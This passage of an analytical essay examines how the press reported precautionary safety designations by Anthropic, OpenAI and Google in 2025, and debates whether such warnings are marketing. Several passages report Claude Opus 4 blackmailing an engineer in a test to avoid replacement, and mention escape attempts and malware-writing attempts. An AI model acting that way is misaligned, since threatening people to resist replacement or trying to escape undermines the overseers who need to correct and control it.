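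The ASL-3 decision did not rest on this test. Anthropic reported the model's behaviour separately from the evaluations behind the safeguards, and wrote that the concerning behaviours did not represent major new risks. Anthropic stated in its announcement that the ASL-3 deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN", and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not stop a model from threatening an engineer.

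Several writers connected the blackmail to the ASL-3 decision anyway. Pastor did so most explicitly in *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, a story for the technology site Xataka On. After comparing the blackmail to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Pastor wrote that Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protocols "in response". He mentioned biological weapons only afterwards, as something the company was "also" evaluating.

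Other stories only implied that blackmail had prompted the safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), which is three short paragraphs long, ends by reporting that Anthropic raised its safeguards to levels reserved for "AI systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". It does not mention weapons, so blackmail is the only danger in the story that readers could take the safeguards to address. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* begins by saying that Anthropic treated the model as "safety-critical" after tests revealed escape attempts and blackmail. This opening suggests the wrong reason for the safeguards, although the next paragraph correctly explains that they concern weapons.

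The same story in The Decoder could also mislead readers about the threshold. It reported that Opus 4 had raised participants' success in the weapons-planning trial by 2.5 times, "just below the ASL-3 threshold". But the limit in question was 2.8, which was the most Anthropic considered acceptable in that one trial, not the capability threshold itself. The story therefore presented the model as below the threshold without explaining why it had received the safeguards anyway.

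Old definitions probably contributed to the mix-up. The words Semafor quoted are almost identical to those in Anthropic's 2023 post. Pastor reprinted most of that post's list of levels, including its statements that current models such as Claude appear to be ASL-2 and that ASL-4 was not yet defined, though by May 2025 Anthropic had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 and tested Opus 4 against them. The 2023 definition of ASL-3 also covered models with "low-level autonomous capabilities", so someone working from the old text had some reason to associate ASL-3 with a model that schemes to preserve itself.

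The mistake matters because many people found the blackmail test contrived, and anyone who thinks the safeguards were a response to it can dismiss them for the same reason. TechRepublic avoided the mistake by discussing blackmail under a separate heading and not linking the test to ASL-3. It also pointed out that Anthropic's engineers had introduced the blackmail option themselves.

### Stories that treated the capability as real

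The clearest example of reading the decision as proof of dangerous capabilities is Marketing AI Institute's *Claude Opus 4 Is Mind-Blowing...and Potentially Terrifying*, an article for business readers. It describes the model as "already capable of the things that Anthropic fears" could lead to catastrophe and doesn't mention that Anthropic was unsure. According to the article, ASL-3 was triggered because Opus 4 "attempted to assist a novice in bioweapon planning" and did so far more effectively than Google. The comparison with Google echoes Kaplan's interview. The word "attempted" suggests that the model took the initiative, but Anthropic had asked the novices in its trial to write such plans.

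The institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, added that ASL-3 "just means they patched the abilities". He had a point, because filters block certain answers without changing the model's underlying abilities. If Opus 4 had the dangerous capability before the safeguards, it still had it afterwards. But Anthropic had not determined whether the model had that capability.

Fortune (2025) reported the caveat backwards and then contradicted it. In the fifteenth of seventeen paragraphs, it attributed to an Anthropic spokesperson the statement that the company had not ruled out that Opus 4 "could meet the ASL-2 threshold". The ordinary safeguards might have been enough, but Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that they weren't. In the next paragraph, Fortune explained that models at the third level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and can pose significant risks, such as helping to develop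 weapons. Readers who noticed both sentences had no way to tell which applied to Opus 4.

### The twelve stories compared

In the table, "caveat" means any statement that Anthropic had not determined, or could not rule out, that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. The last column shows what each writer used "Level 3" or "ASL-3" to describe.

| Story | Headline claim, or opening where marked | Caveat | "Level 3" describes |
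|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | New model triggers stricter safeguards | 6th paragraph | Safeguards |
| CNBC, on NBC DFW | Opening: Anthropic activated a tighter control | Summary and 3rd paragraph | Safeguards |
| The Decoder, launch story | New safety measures target CBRN misuse | Last paragraph | Safeguards |
| RTTNews | Powerful new model gets advanced safety controls | 2nd paragraph, tilted towards safety | Safeguards |
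| TechRepublic | Anthropic "future-proofs" the model with rigorous rules | 4th paragraph, tilted towards safety | Safeguards |
| The American Bazaar | Opening: the model shows "troubling behavior" | 2nd paragraph | Model |
| Fortune | Model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair | 15th paragraph, garbled | Both |
| Axios | Model shows ability to deceive and blackmail | None | Model |
| The Stack | Opening: models tried to write self-propagating malware | None | Both new models |
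| Semafor | Model resorts to blackmail in simulations | None | Neither term used |
| The Decoder, blackmail story | Model blackmailed an engineer | None | Safeguards |
| Marketing AI Institute | Model is mind-blowing and potentially terrifying | None | Safeguards |

None of the nine headlines claims that Opus 4 can help make a weapon. Writers who made mistakes made them in the body of the story, often in a single sentence of background.

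A story could use the label correctly and still misrepresent the decision. Seven of the twelve stories used "Level 3" or "ASL-3" only for the safeguards, but two of those seven, The Decoder's blackmail story and the article by Marketing AI Institute, left out the caveat. Without an explanation that uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards, "Anthropic activated its strictest safeguards" can lead readers to the same conclusion as "Anthropic classified the model as Level 3". Omitting the reason for the safeguards was at least as misleading as Anthropic's inconsistent use of the term.

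The table cannot show how often the press got the decision wrong, because the twelve stories are not a random sample. The Stack and The American Bazaar were included partly because they repeat phrases from Axios, so a single mistake may be counted three times. The stories also differ greatly in reach. A syndicated CNBC report may have reached many times more people than an article for marketers. Some coverage, such as Shibu's story about the blackmail test, did not mention the ASL-3 designation at all, so people who learned about Opus 4 from it could not have misread the designation there.

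With so few stories, the link between a story's main subject and whether it included the caveat is also only suggestive. The best support comes from The Decoder, whose launch story called the step precautionary and ended by noting the uncertainty, while its blackmail story mentioned neither point. The outlet evidently knew about the caveat, so ignorance does not explain the omission. A writer covering the blackmail needs to mention the safeguards only briefly and can easily leave out the reason for them.

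### What "reaching ASL-3" meant to informed readers

Specialists also had trouble with the label. The journalist who wrote the Obsolete article covers AI, had read Anthropic's announcement, and quoted its description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Yet the article's subtitle accuses Anthropic of releasing a model "it classified as risky", and the text says Anthropic was treating Opus 4 "as an ASL-3 model". Kaplan had told Perrigo that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky. The article quotes Kaplan's remark about COVID from the same interview but omits this disclaimer. Pastor and The American Bazaar were far less precise about ASL-3, but both printed the remark and the disclaimer together.

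The article's main accusation depended on what the label meant. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". The journalist argued that the company had released an ASL-3 model without doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels work. After publication, the company added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations" (tests to show when a model is approaching a threshold), and that the current policy had none for ASL-4.

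A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had. The reader quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and asked whether this meant the company had technically not broken its promise.

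That was a fair question, and the answer depends on what "reach" means. If Anthropic reaches ASL-3 when one of its models has the dangerous capability, nobody knew whether the deadline for the promise had passed. If it reaches ASL-3 when it applies the ASL-3 Standard, the deadline passed with the release of Opus 4 at the latest. Elsewhere in the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed more specifically to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before continuing to train a model beyond the point "when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". A harmless model can trigger an evaluation designed to give early warning, so under the old policy, uncertainty about Opus 4 alone would not have excused the company. Whether the model's results would have triggered the 2023 evaluations is a separate question, and Anthropic had replaced that policy by then.

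## How OpenAI and Google worded similar decisions in 2025, and how they were reported

Within about ten weeks of Claude Opus 4's release, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a product with extra safeguards against weapons misuse because they could not determine whether it had crossed a capability threshold. Both were in much the same position as Anthropic but described it differently. OpenAI treated its product as "High capability", while Google reported that its model had reached an alert level. Headlines about OpenAI's decision tended to state the danger as a fact, while several stories about Google's model did not mention it.

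### OpenAI's warning in June 2025

In a blog post of 18 June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It placed its current models, including the reasoning model o3, below that level, so it had not yet designated any model. It also conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

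Most of the headlines were fair to the forecast. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) drew on interviews with OpenAI executives and included a "Reality check", in which Axios explained that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new kinds of weapons. Axios quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, who was more worried about novices copying what experts already know. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, was more cautious than OpenAI, using "may" where OpenAI had written "expect". The most exact headline was BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*.

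Reporters were less careful about whom the models might help. OpenAI defines High capability as meaningful assistance to novices "with basic relevant training", but it put this definition in a footnote and wrote of "people with minimal expertise" in the main text. Axios wrote of people without a background in biology. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune story, went further in its summary, which referred to people with "no scientific background". A model that could enable such people to make a weapon would have to be far more capable than one that helps a biology graduate. BGR, a technology site, avoided the problem by quoting the footnote.

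Nolan also called High the company's "highest risk tier", although OpenAI has a Critical level above it. RTTNews had made the same mistake about ASL-3.

By 2026, at least one writer was treating the forecast as an admission. A Miami Herald story about OpenAI's new biodefence programme cited the June warning and described OpenAI as the company that "told us the danger was real in the first place".

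Some of the June stories also retold Anthropic's decision in a sentence or two. Axios, which had called Claude Opus 4 a Level 3 in May, wrote more accurately that Anthropic had activated "fresh precautions due to the potential risk". eWeek, which published Jackson's story, gave "the model's higher risk" as the reason for the safeguards. Nolan repeated the line from Fortune's May story that models at the third level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds", but left out the garbled caveat that had come with it.

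### What OpenAI decided about ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It added that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, and called its approach precautionary. OpenAI put the same statement on the short web page that introduces the card, so reporters could find it without opening the full document.

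Most of the tests used a version of the system that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the last two tests in the table.

| Test | Comparison | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments, with images | Average person tested: 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert: 42% | Best of the models, but below 42% |
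| Questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Strong PhD expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | Above 63%, but not above 80% |
| 15 virology questions that o3 usually gets wrong | o3 | Failed, like o3 |
| 10 very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | o3: 1.5 right on average | 4 right |

The last result showed the clearest improvement, but it comes from only ten questions. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which gives any other model an advantage over o3.

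Experts who questioned the system found more to worry about. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with it and found that it could answer long requests combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical help, which gave "a clearer pathway to potential harm". OpenAI also invited seven experts to use it for three to five hours each. They saw substantial potential for it to help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the system's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

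None of the seven biological evaluations in the card compared how novices performed with and without the system. Anthropic had at least asked people to write plans. OpenAI's tests could raise or lower its concern, but they could hardly have produced definitive evidence about novices, however capable the system was.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, that the new system was slightly better, and that improvements that each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold. This is sensible, because a developer that waits for one dramatic jump may never see one. But the same argument would apply to almost any successor to o3, so the change of label is a poor measure of how much the system had improved. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis by a specialist who tracks such evaluations, concluded that the agent performed much like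 o3, which OpenAI had put below High in June, in the company's dangerous-capability tests. The labels therefore differ at least as much because of how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept as because of any new ability, and someone who knew only the labels could not have guessed this.

The phrase "no definitive evidence" is also vaguer than "cannot rule out". A developer could use it truthfully with strong but incomplete evidence of danger, or with almost none. The phrase doesn't explain why a lack of evidence should lead to more safeguards. OpenAI gave its reasons in the full card, but the short web page has only the disclaimer and the word "precautionary".

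### How "High capability" became an ability

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, covered the launch for Fortune. The headline ends with "dangerous bioweapon development" and presents the designation as a finding. In her first paragraph, Nolan hedges jokingly that the agent might help users book travel and "just maybe" build a biological weapon. She then reports that OpenAI had classified the agent as having a "high" capability and explains, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

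That is an accurate summary of what High means. But OpenAI had only decided to treat the agent as High, so the definition described capabilities the company could not rule out. Once a reporter replaces "treats as" with "classified as having", adding the definition makes the story more misleading, because readers will take it as a description of what the agent can do.

OpenAI's staff contributed to the confusion. In her third paragraph, Nolan quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote on social media that "the risk is very real". In the fourth, she quotes him saying that "we can't say for sure" that the model can enable a novice to cause severe harm. As with Kaplan's two statements about Claude, the more memorable one comes first. Nolan then reports the precautionary approach and, in the sixth paragraph, the lack of definitive evidence.

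Semafor dropped the hedge from its headline and also quoted OpenAI selectively. It wrote that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from a sentence in which OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this. Semafor left out that part of the sentence and replaced it with "could potentially".

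IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* does not hedge about the capability in its headline or first sentence, which calls the agent "a high bio-risk tool". It also confuses capability with risk. OpenAI's label concerned what the system might do without safeguards. The article presented the version readers would use as high-risk, although OpenAI believed its safeguards had sufficiently reduced that risk.

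A story with an alarming headline could still report the designation carefully. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, titled its story *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* but quoted the disclaimer in full directly after the designation.

### Google's alert threshold

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, described this alert threshold as a flag in a set of "early warning evaluations". A model that sets off the alert may still be short of the critical level, but the alert prompts the company to look more closely before the next round of testing.

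An alert is therefore different from a precautionary designation. It is a test result, and the company must still decide what it believes about the critical level and whether to add safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) contains an example of each. Deep Think is a version of the Gemini model that spends longer on hard problems. In hacking tests, it set off the alert for one critical level, as an earlier Gemini model had, but Google concluded that it had not reached that level and made no precautionary designation. Google already had safeguards for hacking and continued its more frequent testing.

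Deep Think triggered Google's alert for CBRN weapons, and Google could not determine whether the model had reached the critical level. A model reaches that level if it can significantly assist an attacker with few resources, making them substantially more able to cause mass casualties than they would be without generative AI. Google in effect made a precautionary designation, without using that term, when it wrote that it needed further study, called its approach precautionary and added safeguards.

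The strongest evidence came from experts, as it had at OpenAI. Google asked eight internal and seven external specialists to work through attack scenarios with the model and estimate how much it would help. They judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The model's answers to Google's written questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models but did not consistently get an attacker past all the main obstacles. Outside testers also had mixed early results, finding some actionable technical ability along with errors that only an expert would notice.

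Google's wording made the decision hard to follow. In different parts of the card, Google called the alert an "early alert threshold", an "early warning alert threshold" and "early warning". The summary table includes the entry "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached", where CCL means critical capability level. Google explains the decision most plainly on the second-to-last page, where it writes that it added the safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the level.

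Google DeepMind later wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. The report also described a formal label for undecided cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". This is the clearest of the companies' labels because repeating it accurately means including the uncertainty.

The report also shows why alerts are hard to compare over time. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, though it matched or beat Deep Think on the biology benchmarks that Google discussed. Google had revised its framework in the meantime to focus on expected real-world harm. Someone who compared only the alerts might wrongly conclude that the newer model was less capable in biology.

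### Coverage of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google did not draw attention to the decision. Its post announcing the product, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, does not mention weapons. It refers to "planned mitigations for critical capability levels" without explaining the term, and directs readers to the model card for details.

Reporters who relied on the announcement had little reason to look further. Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet* covers the product's mathematical skill and its performance against rivals but does not mention the alert. Two other stories do not mention weapons in the headline or opening: SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025) and Johnivan's (2025) *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date*, written for TechRepublic. Engadget and SiliconANGLE both give the subscription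 price of $250 a month near the top.

The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* shows that a reporter could find the decision in the model card. Its headline is accurate, but the story swaps Google's certain and uncertain findings. It reported that Deep Think "has crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" and "may have reached" the alert level for CBRN weapons. Google had written that the model had reached the alert level and might have reached the critical one. Reporters could also confuse the two thresholds, one of which had several names.

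The newsletter Natural 20 ran a sensational headline saying that AI researchers "WARN" that the model "Might be at" critical capability levels. The warning came from Google itself, but "might be at" describes the finding correctly.

### The three wordings compared

The table below includes only stories that put the safeguards or the danger in their headlines. "Opening" means the first two paragraphs or, for Transformer, the passage that introduces the designation.

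| Wording | Story | Headline | Uncertainty in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered tier (ASL-3) | Perrigo, TIME | About safeguards | "Might", but the full caveat comes later |
| Numbered tier (ASL-3) | RTTNews | About safeguards | Yes, tilted towards safety |
| Numbered tier (ASL-3) | TechRepublic | About safeguards | No, in the 4th paragraph |
| Level name (High) | Nolan, Fortune | Model "has the ability" | Only "just maybe" |
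| Level name (High) | Semafor | Model "raises bioterror risk" | "Might" |
| Level name (High) | IBTimes UK | Model is "High Bio-Risk" | No |
| Level name (High) | Transformer | OpenAI sounds an alarm | Yes, in full |
| Alert below a threshold | The Decoder | "Early warning risks" | Only "fresh safety questions" |
| Alert below a threshold | Natural 20 | Model "might be at" critical levels | General concerns only |

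The coverage differed mainly in its headlines. The three about ASL-3 describe something Anthropic did and make no claim about the model's capability, so they need no hedge. Three of the four about OpenAI's High designation describe the model, and all three omit the uncertainty. Both headlines about Google's alert include it.

The labels plausibly explain the difference in headlines. A company can activate a safeguards standard, so "Anthropic activates ASL-3" is a natural and correct headline. OpenAI's "High capability" describes a model, so a headline writer shortening "treats as High capability" can easily end up with "has the ability". Google's "alert" sounds provisional even to someone who doesn't know what triggered it. With any of these labels, the rest of the story can still be wrong, as it was in Axios's account of "Level 3" and The Decoder's account of Google's alert.

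But the decisions differed in more than wording. Anthropic gave TIME an interview about its safeguards before the release, while OpenAI's researchers discussed the danger on social media and Google mentioned it only in the model card. OpenAI had also been warning of High capability for a month when ChatGPT agent came out, and journalists were ready for the story. Claude's blackmail test was a more dramatic subject than biology, and Deep Think came out with a mathematics result that was easy to report. If Google had called its decision "High capability" but mentioned it only in the model card, Engadget might well still have ignored it.

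The choice of stories also limits the comparison. All four stories about ChatGPT agent are about the biological designation, whereas those in the wider group about Deep Think are mostly ordinary launch stories. Many launch stories about ChatGPT agent may have ignored biology too. The stories therefore give some idea of how reporters worded each decision when they covered it, but not of how often they covered it.

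A better test would compare coverage of OpenAI's later models, for which the company used similar wording after the designation was no longer new. The *GPT-5* system card repeats the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word, introducing it with "Similarly to ChatGPT agent". In its *GPT-5.6 August update* of August 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High capability in biology and chemistry. The wording is the more likely cause if headlines about the later models made the same claims as those of July 2025, but if reporters stopped mentioning the designation, much of the original alarm probably came from its being OpenAI's first.

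## The case for and against reading the designations as marketing

### The precedent of GPT-2

Six years before it designated ChatGPT agent, OpenAI faced accusations that its warnings were advertising. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications*. The main fear was that someone would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

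Many researchers did not believe OpenAI's explanation for holding back GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academics who study language processing as largely negative. Some of them argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only have held it back to generate media hype. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, founder of the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering PR tactic.

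The critics' one good piece of evidence was that OpenAI had let reporters try the full model, while other researchers could not fully verify or replicate its results. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the uproar by saying that part of the idea was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. So OpenAI did want attention, but it could have wanted it because it believed the danger was real.

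Some of the press made the opposite mistake and exaggerated the danger. IEEE Spectrum recalled complaints about self-promotion, but also an overblown media reaction in which articles about "dangerous" technology fed a Frankenstein narrative. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had called the February decision a smart precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

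OpenAI released the full model that November, writing that this completed its original plan for a staged release and that the full version would help people detect text written by GPT-2. The release did not settle whether the delay had been a stunt, because it was consistent both with the view that the danger had never existed and with the view that the delay had given people time to prepare.

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it did not gain customers from the publicity or lose any by withholding the model. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put their designated models on sale immediately, so they had more to gain from a warning, but their precautions were also more expensive.

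### Who made the accusation in 2025

Among the stories about Claude Opus 4, The Stack's came closest to calling the designation marketing. The writer found the risks low on "a close read" and thought a cynic could be forgiven for wondering about the "potential marketing utility" of such warnings, given that Anthropic was competing with over 1,700 models. This was only a suspicion, and the writer offered no evidence about Anthropic's motives.

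The close read also relied partly on the wrong tests. To show that the risks were low, the writer quoted Anthropic's statement that both new models were far from speeding up the computational design of pathogens. Tests of that ability mattered mainly for the higher ASL-4 threshold. A model could do badly on them and still help a novice follow a known procedure, which was the danger behind the ASL-3 decision. The story's other evidence, from expert red-teamers, was relevant to that danger but mixed.

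Some members of the public mocked OpenAI's June 2025 forecast about biology. In one online discussion, a person joked that users would need a premium subscription for help with bioweapons, and another ridiculed the idea that a company would announce such a danger and then release the model anyway. The second objection makes sense to anyone who has heard about the danger but not the safeguards. OpenAI held that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to permit a release. Someone who doubts this claim has reason to worry about the safeguards, rather than to conclude that the danger is invented.

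Neither of the two most prominent critics that autumn was discussing designations. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means using fear to obtain rules that favour established companies. Sacks was replying to an essay by Clark about AI in general. 404 Media quoted Clark's comparison of AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and reported that he wanted companies to be open about what they were building.

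The dispute was about legislation. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected the charge. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended the company. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had repeated the accusation, again about Amodei's strategy as a whole.

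Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and US senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought companies were using questionable studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models, whose weights anyone can download.

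LeCun was therefore attacking a report in which Anthropic claimed that an incident had happened. A company claims much less when it makes a precautionary designation. He had also held this view for years. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported, a year and a half before Opus 4 came out, that he had accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. People who quote Sacks or LeCun against the ASL-3 decision are applying a general opinion about AI companies to a case that neither was addressing.

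### Three separate accusations

"It's just marketing" can mean that calling a model dangerous advertises its power, that warnings help a company obtain favourable rules, or that nobody outside the company can check the evidence. These accusations need different evidence, and any one of them can be true without the others.

A warning can advertise a model because the abilities that make it dangerous also make it useful. A model that could guide a novice through virology could presumably also help a paying biologist, and customers with no interest in biology may take the warning as a sign of general intelligence. The company can then present itself as the responsible supplier of a powerful product. In 2026, Altman accused Anthropic, his main rival, of "fear-based marketing" over its warning about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

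It is less clear that this kind of advertising works. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* argued that constant talk of danger may be a losing brand strategy, and cited an NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its potential benefits. Fortune reported a complaint by Baker, another of Amodei's critics, that Amodei was fuelling the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. But a bad reputation hurts the whole industry, while the attention goes mostly to the company that gives the warning, so a warning could still benefit that company.

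The accusation of regulatory capture has some basis in how these policies came about. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise them in 2023 and now works on Anthropic's, has written that one original goal was to try out practices that regulation could later draw on. He expects lawmakers to find it much easier to require what developers already do. A working ASL-3 Standard could thus become a model for a legal requirement, which would be hardest to meet for developers of open models. Claude runs on systems where Anthropic can filter questions and answers, but someone who downloads an open model can run it without any filters.

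But none of this shows that Anthropic wanted to shut out its rivals, and wanting a practice to become law is normal for anyone who thinks it prevents harm. The uneven effect on open models is also ambiguous, because if the danger is real, models that nobody can filter need the most attention. The accusers have interests too, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and LeCun worked for a company that had released open models, but that doesn't make them wrong either.

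The complaint about thin or secret evidence does not depend on anyone's motive. A security consultant called Anthropic's report on the cyberattack "90% Flex 10% Value" because it lacked the technical traces that defenders could have used to look for the same attack. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a response to the ASL-3 decision, examines whether the companies' tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs develop bioweapons. The complaint about evidence is the most useful of the three accusations because a developer can answer it by publishing more or by letting outsiders test the model.

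### The case for suspicion

The best argument for reading the Opus 4 designation as marketing rests on how Anthropic made and announced the decision. Anthropic wrote the rules, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and judged the results. Perrigo noted that the company could change or abandon its voluntary policy at will, and that breaking it carried no external penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation. Anthropic had updated the policy on 14 May 2025, as *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out, eight days before it announced the decision.

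Outsiders also could not check the most important part of the reasoning. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic declined to describe the specific threats it had prioritised, because doing so might encourage people to attempt them. That is a sensible reason, but a company with a weak case could give it too. The safeguards themselves make checking harder, because a sceptic who buys access to Opus 4 and asks it for help with a pathogen will run into the filters. Anthropic can exempt organisations it has vetted, but it decides who qualifies.

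The publicity is another reason to read the designation as marketing. Anthropic released the model and the warning on the same day, and Perrigo had an exclusive. Kaplan had spoken to TIME earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising the safeguards, and a company that regarded the matter as routine would not have needed to brief a magazine weeks ahead.

The timing is very weak evidence of marketing, since developers normally publish their test results with the model, and a warning a month after the release would have been much worse. Anthropic could have exaggerated, because it judged itself and withheld details, but that doesn't show that it did. The exclusive is the best evidence that Anthropic wanted attention for the decision. But a company that feared being misread might also prefer to explain a difficult decision to one reporter with time to listen, and Perrigo did print Anthropic's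 disclaimer.

The suspicion of marketing also fits some companies better than others. Google didn't mention weapons in its announcement of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and it explained its precaution most plainly near the end of the model card. A company that wanted to use the warning to advertise its model's power would hardly put it there, so Google's case is evidence against marketing as a general explanation for the designations.

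### What the safeguards cost

If Anthropic wanted only publicity, it chose a more expensive method than it needed. The ASL-3 safeguards had continuing costs, while Clark's essay attracted the White House's attention without requiring any filters.

The filters would block some customers' legitimate questions. In its report, Anthropic called such errors inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Perrigo reported that stricter filters would have made Claude less helpful than its rivals, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep that range narrow. Kaplan told him that the company was targeting only "the most pernicious" misuses, such as pandemics, and leaving out some weapons that could kill on a smaller scale.

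Anthropic described the extra computing load from the filters as "only moderate" and gave no figure. It offered $25,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size, to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past all the protections.

Staff time probably cost more. According to Karnofsky, making the model resistant to jailbreaks required many departments to work together to build the filters into the product, answer customer complaints and decide on exemption requests. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like its policy. The security work may have been just as demanding, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity. The weights are among the company's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them from theft even if the model had no biological capabilities.

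Anthropic limited these costs by reserving the right to turn the measures off if it determined that the model did not cross the threshold. A promise is less impressive when the company can easily withdraw it. But an honest precaution also has to be reversible, since a developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous should be able to act on the answer when it finds out.

### Whether the costs make the warning credible

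A costly signal is an action that persuades because it would not be worthwhile for someone making a false claim. A long car warranty is an example, since a manufacturer that knew its cars were unreliable would expect to lose money on repairs.

A precautionary designation is weaker evidence of a developer's sincerity than a warranty is of a product's quality, because the safeguards cost the same whether or not the model is dangerous. A sincere developer cannot rule out the danger, while a cynical one has tests that cleared its model. Both pay for the safeguards and gain from the publicity, but only the sincere developer also gains from reducing a risk it believes in. The designation therefore distinguishes between them only if the safeguards cost more than the publicity is worth, but less than the publicity and the reduced risk are worth together.

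A rough calculation shows how easily that condition could fail. Perrigo put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $2 billion; the other figures here are invented. Suppose Opus 4 brought in a quarter of that revenue, or $500 million, running the model cost half of that, and the filters added 5% to the running cost. The filters would then cost $12.5 million a year.

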